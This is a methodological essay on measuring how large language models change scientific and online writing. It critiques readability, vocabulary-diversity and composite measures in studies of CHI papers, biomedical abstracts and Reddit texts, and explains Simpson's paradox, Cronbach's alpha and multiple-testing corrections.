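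Yasseri and colleagues also concluded that the two editions have equally rich vocabularies, because Herdan's index differed by less than 1 per cent. But the index is a ratio of logarithms, which understates differences in vocabulary size. In samples of several million words, the gap between 0.8167 and 0.8218 means the main edition had roughly 8 per cent more distinct words.

### Forty-four years of CHI papers

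*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full text of 14,262 papers, or 115.5 million words, from the 1982 to 2026 editions of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. It mainly compares papers from 2021–2023 with those from 2024–2026, because the 2024 papers were submitted in September 2023 and were the first that could have been written with widespread use of chatbots.

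| Measure | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean word length (characters) | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Words of seven or more characters (%) | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Lexical density (%) | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| Nominalisations per 10,000 words | 541 | 628 |
| Passives per 10,000 words | 110.8 | 97.1 |
| Hedges per 10,000 words | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| Words per sentence | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| MTLD (higher is more varied) | 91.4 | 108.6 |
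| Yule's K (lower is more varied) | 95.9 | 83.7 |
| Flesch reading ease | 29.4 | 22.3 |

Every measure in the table except hedges changed more than it had between any earlier pair of consecutive three-year periods. MTLD, Yule's K, TTR, windowed TTR and entropy all indicate more varied vocabulary, whether calculated on whole papers or only on their first 1,500 words.

CHI sentences became shorter, which alone would have raised the Flesch score by about 1 point, but the score fell by 7. Longer words must therefore have lowered it by about 8 points, which corresponds to a rise from roughly 1.82 to 1.92 syllables per word. The score alone does not show that sentences became shorter.

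Kosch and colleagues found the same decline in readability with two other formulas, the Coleman-Liau index and the Automated Readability Index. Both count characters instead of syllables, so a faulty syllable counter can't explain the result. But they also combine word length with sentence length, so they can hide the same disagreement. The paper also describes the fall in reading ease as 24.1 per cent, but a percentage has no clear meaning on a scale that can go below zero.

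The shorter sentences and the higher lexical density may be the same change. Multiplying the two measures gives about 13.4 content words per sentence in both periods, while function words fall from about 9.5 to 8.4. The typical sentence kept its content words and lost one function word. (This is approximate, because it multiplies summary values instead of working through each paper.)

Kosch and colleagues got a consistent result from a classifier trained to tell the two periods apart using only 157 function words, which reached an AUC of 0.86. The most predictive feature was a decline in "of". They suggest that authors increasingly pack information into noun phrases, for example by writing "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface".

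This kind of compression lowers reading ease even though it adds no long words. For example, a sentence of 20 words and 36 syllables scores 34.3. Compressing the phrase removes "of" and "the", so the sentence has 18 words and 34 syllables and scores 28.8. The shorter sentence scores lower because losing two one-syllable words raises its average number of syllables per word.

Dropping "of" and "the" also raises mean word length, lexical density and probably MTLD, since few words repeat as often. It raises the rate of nominalisations too, because there are fewer words in total. The change in lexical density would account for a rise of about 5 per cent in that rate. The actual rise was 16 per cent, so nominalisations did become more common, but the record changes in the table are not all independent findings.

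### When the change began

Kosch and colleagues argue that language models sped up a change that had already started. They fitted two straight lines to each measure's yearly values and estimated the year where the lines break from the data. For the share of long words, the break came in 2021, in papers submitted in September 2020, long before ChatGPT. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, which might have contributed to the change, although words lengthened by about the same amount in short and long papers.

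The decline probably did start early, but most of it came later. Reading ease fell by 4.0 points between 2020 and 2023 and by 9.7 points between 2023 and 2026. When a decline gets steeper over time, fitting two straight lines to it can place the break well before the steepest part.

One of the paper's comparisons makes the latest drop in reading ease look more exceptional than it was. The score fell by 5.0 points between 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.9 points between 1982 and 2020, but the 1982 papers scored unusually low. The score was 37.7 through the 1980s and 1990s, 5.4 points above the 2020 figure. Kosch and colleagues treat the 2026 results as provisional until another year of data confirms them.

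### Language-technology papers, feature by feature

A before-and-after comparison can't separate a change in style from a change in subject. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) uses two datasets to address this. The first contains 37,760 papers on language technology, from 2020–2022 and from July 2023 to the end of 2024. The second contains 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, each paired with a version that GPT-3.5 had improved. Because both versions cover the same subject, differences between them should come from the model.

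Individual words show why the second dataset matters. "Prompt" as a noun rose from 169 to 910 uses per million words between the two periods, but this reflects a new research topic. "Enhance" rose from 127 to 403, and GPT-3.5's edits also increased it, from 198 to 1,306, so its rise is much better evidence of AI editing.

Miletić and Falk then reduced about 1,000 features to 24, which they used in a logistic regression. The newer papers and the GPT-3.5 versions had longer words, more adverbial clauses and more proper nouns. The older papers and the unedited texts had more conjunctions, compounds and brackets. The features separated the two periods only weakly, with an AUC of 0.65, as one would expect if many later authors used little or no AI.

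The finding on compounds is hard to reconcile with the explanation of the CHI results, because "user interface adaptation" is itself a compound. Both findings could still be correct, since the CHI study inferred compression from function words without counting compounds, and GPT-3.5 is much older than the models available to authors in 2026.

The two datasets gave opposite results for stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Higher use was a sign of later papers in one and of unedited passages in the other. The regression may have created part of this conflict, because it estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Texts with longer words usually have fewer stopwords. Suppose the later papers had 2 per cent fewer stopwords than the earlier ones, but 5 per cent fewer would be expected from their longer words. The regression would then treat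 frequent stopwords as a sign of a later paper, even though stopwords had become rarer. The raw stopword rates for each period would settle the question.

The vocabulary results also conflict. Miletić and Falk report higher entropy in AI-assisted text, which suggests more variety, but a lower Simpson's D, which they interpret as less variety. In its usual form, D is the probability that two randomly chosen words are the same, so a lower value means more variety. If their software used this form, the D result agrees with entropy. If it used one minus that probability, the two measures do disagree.

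In the same study, twenty language-technology researchers judged 200 pairs of passages. They tended to find GPT-3.5's version clearer, by an average of 0.44 on a scale where 2 is a strong preference, even though the GPT versions had longer words, which lower a Flesch score. The preference is unsurprising because some of the prompts included a request for clearer text, but it is still a reason not to assume that a paper with a lower Flesch score is harder for specialists to read.

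### Counting one word at a time

The most direct alternative to a composite score is to count each word separately. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) did this for more than 14 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*. They used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project the share of abstracts that would contain it in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual share.

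They report both the difference and the ratio, because the ratio is more useful for rare words and the difference for common ones. "Delves" occurred in 28 times as many abstracts as expected but was still rare. "Potential" had a modest ratio, but it exceeded its projection by 4.5 percentage points, which amounts to tens of thousands of abstracts.

Word counts can also distinguish changes in style from changes in subject. During the Covid pandemic, nearly all the words that became unusually frequent were content words such as "respiratory". In 2024 nearly all were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. Long words of either kind would lower a readability score in the same way.

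A word's excess sets a minimum for the share of texts that a chatbot helped to write. In Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak's *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), half of the abstracts from December 2025 contain "these", compared with an expected 33 per cent. If β is the share of AI-assisted abstracts, then

β = (q − p) / (a − p)

where q is the observed share of abstracts containing the word, p the expected share without AI, and a the share among AI-assisted abstracts. Nobody can observe a directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so β is at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 per cent.

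To get closer to the true figure, Holzwarth and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a long list of markers. Their estimates for December 2025 were 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers. This method is a composite again, but a reasonable one, because almost every word on the list had become more common. They assumed that human usage would have continued along its 2018–2022 trend, so the estimates will be too high if people have picked up these words from chatbots.

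Combining marker words becomes riskier as models change. In the CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 in the same years. Between 2024 and 2026, the total for the two words fell only from 1.47 to 1.29, although "delve" had almost disappeared and "underscore" had increased by nearly half.

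### A composite of five variances

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether texts by different people are becoming more alike. The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. Most are stories from a Reddit writing forum, local news articles from Patch, and computer-science abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, all published since 2018.

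For each text, they calculated TTR, entropy, the Simpson index, a measure of words used only once, and mean dependency distance. They then calculated how much each feature varied between the texts of each month, and averaged the five variances:

composite for a month = (V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + V₄ + V₅) / 5

A low score means that the month's texts resemble one another on these features. Their vocabulary may still be rich, because an average can rise while the variation around it shrinks, as in the earlier example of tree depths.

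Averaging variances also avoids a common kind of cancellation, because reversing a scale doesn't change its variance. When vocabulary becomes more varied, the Simpson index falls and TTR rises, so adding the two would partly cancel the change.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Sourati and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha to check whether the five variances belong in one score. Psychologists normally use it for questionnaires, to see whether people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others. Here it shows whether months that are high on one variance tend to be high on the others.

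α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of their total)

The number of parts, k, is five, and the "variances of the parts" describe how much each monthly series fluctuates over time. Alpha is 0 if the series are unrelated, because the variance of their total then equals the sum of their separate variances, and 1 if all five move in step by equal amounts.

Alpha can also be negative, which is a sign that the parts cancel when added, as Biber's noun-modifying phrases and finite clauses do. At a correlation of −0.5, the two rescaled rates and their total each have a variance of 1, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/1), or −2.

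When the parts have equal variances, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for r gives a better sense of what the published values mean.

| Texts | Alpha | 95% interval | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | 0.965 | 0.951–0.976 | 0.85 |
| Local news | 0.722 | 0.604–0.813 | 0.34 |
| Reddit stories | 0.708 | 0.595–0.796 | 0.33 |

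For the abstracts, the composite is very internally consistent. Even if four of the variances were perfectly correlated, the fifth would have to correlate with them at about 0.62 to produce an alpha this high. The composite therefore describes the monthly changes in all five reasonably well.

The other two values meet the usual threshold of 0.7 but are much less reassuring, because a composite can meet it even when one of its parts moves against the rest. For example, an alpha of 0.71 could arise if four variances correlated with one another at 0.80 and the fifth correlated with each of them at −0.38.

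A high alpha doesn't show what the features have in common. Four of the five measure how words repeat, and only dependency distance measures grammar, so some agreement is expected. The vocabulary features also depend on text length. If authors began writing texts of more similar length, the variances of those features would tend to shrink together even if nobody's vocabulary had changed. The study does not use windowed TTR or otherwise hold length fixed.

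Shared trends also raise alpha. Two series that both decline over seven years will correlate even if their monthly movements are unrelated, and the variance among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. Calculating alpha from month-to-month changes would show how much of the agreement remains without the trend.

### The composite and its parts

The best evidence for the composite comes from the separate curves Sourati and colleagues published for its five features. Each feature's variance shrank after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, so the average does not hide a feature that became more diverse overall. This matters most for the news and Reddit texts, where alpha does not rule out such a feature. But the curves use standardised scales and come without separate estimates, so they show the direction of each change better than its size.

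The separate curves also show that the averages of the features rose while their variances fell, which the composite leaves out. This largely resolves an apparent conflict with the CHI study. Kosch and colleagues say their results contradict those of Sourati and colleagues because vocabulary at CHI became more varied. But both results can be right, because MTLD measures variety within a paper and the composite measures differences between texts.

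The CHI study includes one measure of similarity between papers, the share of four-word sequences that occur in at least two of them. This share averaged 0.39 per cent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 per cent in 2026. The temporary rise is weak evidence of convergence. Calculating the variance of MTLD between papers for each year would test the claim more directly.

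The evidence that AI caused the narrowing is weaker than the evidence that the narrowing happened. Among the abstracts, the composite score fell nearly three times as fast after ChatGPT's launch as before. In local news it dropped abruptly at the launch, probably too soon for widespread use of ChatGPT to fully explain the drop. The estimated share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in the composite score for abstracts and Reddit stories but not for news. The Reddit result is weak evidence because the test used delays of up to 20 months in data that ended only 24 months after the launch.

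### A different composite for rewritten texts

An experiment gives stronger evidence that AI rewriting can make texts more alike. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. According to the journal's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2026), rewriting reduced variation in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent.

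This figure comes from a different composite, though. The researchers first averaged the five features within each text and then calculated the variance of that average between texts. The order matters, because the result now depends on how the features correlate. With two features that each have a variance of 1,

variance of their average = (1 + r) / 2

If r falls from 0.8 to 0.2, this variance falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, although neither feature has become less diverse. The direction of each scale also matters again, because the Simpson index could cancel part of TTR. The published alphas apply only to the monthly composite, so they don't rule out either problem.

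The results are also less uniform than the headline range suggests. The main table covers 12 combinations of two instructions, three models and two kinds of text. The variance fell in 11 of them, and 10 of those falls were statistically significant, including one of 18 per cent. The variance rose by 23 per cent in the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of abstracts.

Sourati and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite four other collections, using twelve instructions for each. The variance fell in 41 of these 48 cases, most consistently for speeches in the US Congress, where it dropped by 40 to 64 per cent. It rose in six, and asking for plain language or more natural English increased it by about 15 per cent for Facebook posts. Most rewriting therefore made texts more alike by this score. But the experiment did not hold length fixed, and Shan and colleagues found that editing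 tends to change a text's length. Separate variances for the five features would show whether the exceptions come from vocabulary, from grammar or only from a change in how the features correlate.

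## How an aggregate can move against its parts, and how to check

The monthly composite that Sourati and colleagues built from five variances fell, as did all five variances. This is partly guaranteed by arithmetic, because a sum or average with fixed positive weights must fall when every measure in it falls.

An aggregate with fixed weights can still move against most of its parts. Liu gives rates for eleven of the seventeen features in GPT-2's text, and seven of the eleven fell over ten generations of self-training. Their total would nevertheless have risen by about 11 per cent, from 103 to 114 per 1,000 tokens, because the regular past tense gained about 26 while the seven declining features together lost about 17. (The rates come from a sample with different decoding settings, so the totals are approximate.)

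A true reversal, in which an aggregate moves in the opposite direction from all of its parts, requires the weights to change. Only one of five common mechanisms produces it.

| Mechanism | Effect on the aggregate | True reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite changes cancel | It stays flat or follows the larger change | No |
| Text length or the denominator changes | Two versions of one measure disagree | No |
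| The mix of texts changes | The pooled mean can move against every group | Yes |
| The measure never contained the features | The two change independently | No |
| The spread narrows | The mean stays where it was | No |

### Opposite changes that cancel

In human writing, a count of all complex constructions can stay flat while noun phrases replace clauses. GPT-4o's surplus of participial clauses can offset its shortage of passives in the same way. In the CHI papers, shorter sentences raised the Flesch score, but longer words lowered it by more. Pooling results across models can also hide a model that moves the other way. Shan and colleagues found that entropy fell across three pooled editing models, although GPT-OSS-120B raised it.

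An analyst who knows the formula can find cancellation fairly easily by multiplying each part's change by its weight, which gives the part's contribution in the units of the total. Percentage changes alone are a poor guide. In Liu's experiment, discourse markers more than doubled but added only about 2 per 1,000 tokens to the total above, while a 14 per cent fall in coordination removed nearly 5.

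### Changes of length and denominator

In Liu's experiment, relative clauses became rarer per word but may have become more common per sentence. Chatbots' peer reviews had a lower TTR than human ones partly because they were longer. In such cases both figures are correct and no trend has reversed, because the figures measure different things.

Length can also create a pattern that has little to do with style. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, re-examined the finding that people in conversation match each other's style. Earlier researchers had recorded only whether each turn contained a given kind of word, such as an article. If every word has a probability p of being an article, then for a turn of L words

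chance of at least one article = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each word has a 6 per cent chance of being an article (p = 0.06), the chance that a turn contains at least one is 46 per cent for ten words and 92 per cent for forty. Long turns tend to draw long replies, so a turn with an article tends to precede a reply with one, even if the speakers aren't copying each other. Gao and colleagues tested this on 51,498 turns from Supreme Court hearings. When they held reply length fixed, the measured matching by lawyers fell by a factor of about 4.8 for articles and 6.7 for impersonal pronouns. Some matching remained, including in personal pronouns.

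Cutting every text to the same length removes this problem, but the samples can then cover different sections of short and long texts. Kosch and colleagues measured vocabulary in the first 1,500 words of each CHI paper, which is 41 per cent of a typical paper from 1982–1995 but only 15.5 per cent of one from 2018–2026. The recent samples therefore contain mostly opening sections. A moving window avoids this because it covers the whole paper.

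### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when a change in the mix of texts makes an aggregate move in the opposite direction from its parts. Suppose a collection contains chatbot answers and academic texts, and the syntax trees become shallower in both.

| | Depth before | Share before | Depth after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5.0 | 80% | 4.8 | 40% |
| Academic texts | 7.0 | 20% | 6.8 | 60% |
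| All texts | 5.4 | 100% | 6.0 | 100% |

Depth falls by 0.2 in each group, but the pooled mean rises by 0.6. The change in the mean has two components:

change = Σ (average share × change in depth) + Σ (average depth × change in share)

Each average is over the two periods, and each sum is over the groups. The first sum, −0.2, is the change within the groups. The second, 0.4 × 6.9 − 0.4 × 4.9 = +0.8, is the effect of the new mix of groups.

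A much smaller shift in the academic share would have been enough to produce a reversal. At 30 per cent, the pooled mean would have stayed at 5.4, and at any higher share it would have risen. If the share had stayed at 20 per cent, the mean would have fallen to 5.2. Statisticians call holding the share fixed in this way standardisation.

*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) reports a real case from more than a billion Reddit comments. It groups users by the year of their first post and calculates average comment length, presumably in characters.

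| Year of first post | Average length in 2010 | Average length in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 223 | 244 |
| 2008 | 204 | 225 |
| 2009 | 189 | 214 |
| 2010 | 184 | 199 |
| 2011 | – | 177 |
| 2012 | – | 167 |
| 2013 | – | 164 |
| All users | 193 | 174 |

Every group that was present in both years wrote longer comments in 2013, but the overall average fell because newer users wrote shorter comments and there were far more of them. For the average to be as low as 174, users who joined from 2011 onwards must have accounted for at least about 70 per cent of the weight in it.

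Splitting the data once may not be enough. Barbosa and colleagues also found that users seemed to post more each month the longer they stayed on Reddit, even among those who joined in the same year. When they split these users again by how long they stayed, the rise largely disappeared. The frequent posters had posted often from the start, and the average rose because less frequent posters left. The growth in comment length remained after the same split, among both short-lived and long-lived users.

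In stylometry, the clearest true reversal is the correlation between TTR and entropy, which changes sign when text length is held fixed. Zanotto and Aroyehun's pooled result for tree depth is only a near reversal, because it agreed with the results for some decoding settings. A similar reversal could occur in the CHI proceedings, where four-page papers called Notes made up 18 to 28 per cent of the proceedings from 2006 to 2015 and disappeared after 2017. Plain TTR is higher in short texts, so the conference average could have fallen over those years even if TTR had risen slightly in both Notes and longer papers. The main comparison by Kosch and colleagues starts in 2021, so it avoids this problem.

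Even after the data is split, which figure to use depends on the question. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) distinguishes observing a reversal from deciding how to act on it. Someone asking whether writers have simplified their grammar needs the two separate means, while someone choosing a parser for the whole collection needs the pooled 6.0, because the parser will have to process that mix. The choice also depends on why the mix changed. If people wrote more academic texts because chatbots had made it easier, the larger academic share is itself an effect of AI, and standardisation would remove that effect.

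### Missing features and narrower spreads

In Liu's experiment, questions nearly disappeared but tree depth did not fall, and windowed TTR cannot detect words that a chatbot repeats across essays. These cases look like reversals mainly because names such as "complexity" and "diversity" are broader than what the formulas measure. An analyst can check whether a score reflects a feature by adding the feature to a few sentences, or removing it, and recalculating the score. If the score hardly changes, it is not evidence about that feature.

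A mean can also stay the same while the texts become more alike, as with the reading grades of Llama 2's news articles. Detecting this requires a separate test. In their rewriting experiment, Sourati and colleagues used Levene's test, which measures how far each text lies from the middle of its group and compares the groups' average distances. The test assumes the groups are unrelated, but each rewritten text was paired with its original, which probably made the test too likely to miss a real difference.

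However, a narrow spread can have a mundane explanation. In the essays that Kendro and colleagues collected, windowed TTR had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 within each human group and 0.01 to 0.02 within each ChatGPT model. The ChatGPT essays were longer, and an average over more windows fluctuates less. If the windows were independent, GPT-3.5's extra length would reduce a spread of 0.04 to about 0.03, so length explains only a small part of the difference. Each human group also contained thirty writers, while each model's thirty essays came from one system answering the same question repeatedly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much ChatGPT's style would vary across thirty different users.

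### A checking procedure

The order of these steps matters, because a mistake in an early step can produce misleading signs later on.

1. Fix the text length and the denominator. If sentence length has changed, report rates both per word and per sentence. Report the change in length as well, because shortening a text may be part of what an AI editor does.
2. Split the texts by register and by model, and compare the direction of change in each group with the pooled direction. *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018) counts a reversal when more than half of the groups disagree with the pooled trend, which is a looser definition than the one used here. It also points out that groups can differ greatly in level while all their trends are flat, so the analyst should look at the levels too.
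3. List the parts of the aggregate with their signs and their contributions to the total. Add any features of interest that the aggregate leaves out, and compare the spreads as well as the means.
4. Compare the result with human text that has gone through the same process, as Liu did by fine-tuning GPT-2 on human writing. For published texts, earlier years can serve as a control. Kosch and colleagues trained their function-word classifier on a second split of the papers, at 2014, to see how well it separated two periods when little was happening.
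5. Check the feature counts by hand in both sets of texts, and clean the texts first. The publisher's copyright notice, which appeared more often in some years than others, had created an apparent decline in stock phrasing at CHI until Kosch and colleagues removed it.
6. Only then decide whether a composite is justified. It is a fair description if its parts move together in most groups. If they don't, it may still be useful for prediction.

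The second step requires choosing groups. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) describes a method that systematically searches a dataset for splits that reverse a trend. The method can reveal groups that nobody had thought of, but a search over many splits will also find some reversals by chance.

For the fourth step, Wang recommends designs that separate an author's style from the circumstances of writing. Researchers can compare the same authors across genres, different authors within one conversation, or parallel texts with the same content. These designs suit AI editing because an original and its edited version are already parallel texts.

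### The costs of counting features separately

A per-feature analysis involves many tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, each feature that has not changed still has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to. For 17 independent tests,

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^17 = 0.58

Features are seldom independent, and the chance of at least one false positive can be anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent, depending on how they are related. Splitting the data makes the problem worse. The RAID collection would allow 67 features to be tested for eleven models in eight domains, which means 5,896 tests and about 295 false positives if nothing has changed.

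Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. Liu's correlations between depth and decay in five models had p-values of 0.002, 0.009, 0.019, 0.042 and 0.140. The first two pass their thresholds of 0.010 and 0.0125. The third exceeds its threshold of 0.0167, so only two of the four results below 0.05 remain significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts, and would accept three here. It suits an exploratory search, where a few false positives do little harm.

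In very large collections, corrections hardly help, because almost any difference is statistically significant. Kosch and colleagues therefore also report Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random paper from the later period scores higher than a random paper from the earlier period, minus the chance that it scores lower. Cliff's delta for the share of long words was 0.57, so the later paper would have the larger share in nearly four out of five random pairs.

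Faulty detectors are another cost. The number of items a program flags is

flagged = true number × recall / precision

where recall is the share of real cases it finds and precision is the share of its hits that are correct. Constant errors cancel when the analyst compares two periods, but changing ones do not. If the true number of passives stays at 100 and recall drops from 70 to 60 per cent, the count falls by 14 per cent. Liu argues that detector noise weakens a correlation and is unlikely to create one. That is right for random errors, but a detector that gradually gets worse at finding one kind of construction would produce a false decline.

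Detecting a change in a rare feature takes a lot of text. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a construction's rate has halved, an analyst comparing two collections needs about 8,400 words in each for passives, at 5.6 per 1,000 words, and about 200,000 in each for subjunctives, at 0.24 per 1,000. The analyst will need more if the occurrences cluster in a few texts.

The hardest problem to correct is the researcher's freedom to choose. There are 65,535 ways to divide 17 features into two groups, so someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a division that looks meaningful. Even honest decisions leave room for doubt. Shan and colleagues began with 26 features and kept 14, partly based on how much each improved prediction. Liu left long words and ellipses out of the main panel, although including them would only have lowered the pooled correlation from 0.54 to 0.52.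 Reporting the alternatives, as Liu did, partly addresses this doubt. Kosch and colleagues did the same for their definition of a long word, and every cut-off from five to nine letters gave a Cliff's delta between 0.54 and 0.58.

Preregistration is better protection. The researcher publishes the features, their grouping and the planned tests before looking at the results. Liu did part of this for the five extra features by fixing their depth labels before measuring any decay. Liu acknowledges that no outside registry recorded the commitment, so readers have to take it on trust.

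Mixed-effects models deal with repeated measurements, such as the five decay rates that Liu has for each feature, one from each language model. Liu's version adds a term for each feature:

decay of feature f in model m = a + b × depth of f + u_f + error

Here u_f is the part of a feature's behaviour that recurs across models and that depth does not explain. The estimate of b remained positive and significant (p < 0.001). Liu could not add a similar term for each language model, because five are too few to estimate how much models vary. The result is therefore stronger evidence about other features than about other models.

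### When one number is the better tool

A single number works well when the analyst needs to make a decision more than to describe the text. Shan and colleagues averaged the scores of their stylometric classifier and the Llama version of EditLens. The combination separated edited from generated text with an AUC of 0.99, slightly better than either detector alone. But it separated human from edited text with an AUC of 0.94, which was worse than EditLens alone.

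A predictive composite also depends on the texts used to build it. Wang cites an experiment in which a classifier based on three-letter sequences identified authors with 100 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent when the researchers swapped the training and test domains. Analysts should retest such a score whenever the mix of texts changes.

For monitoring, a composite can be more sensitive than any of its parts. Suppose five measures have equal and independent noise. Averaging them divides the noise by √5, or about 2.2, so a change that affects all five equally stands out 2.2 times as clearly as in a single measure. If the change affects only one measure, averaging divides the change by five, and it stands out less than half as clearly as in that measure alone. If two measures change by equal amounts in opposite directions, the average stays the same.

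A composite also raises fewer false alarms. A company that checked 17 independent features of its chatbot's output every month, each with a 5 per cent threshold, would get at least one false alarm in 58 per cent of months. Checking a single composite at the same threshold would reduce that to 5 per cent. After an alarm, the analyst can test the separate features on a fresh sample, so that a chance fluctuation in the first sample isn't mistaken for the cause.
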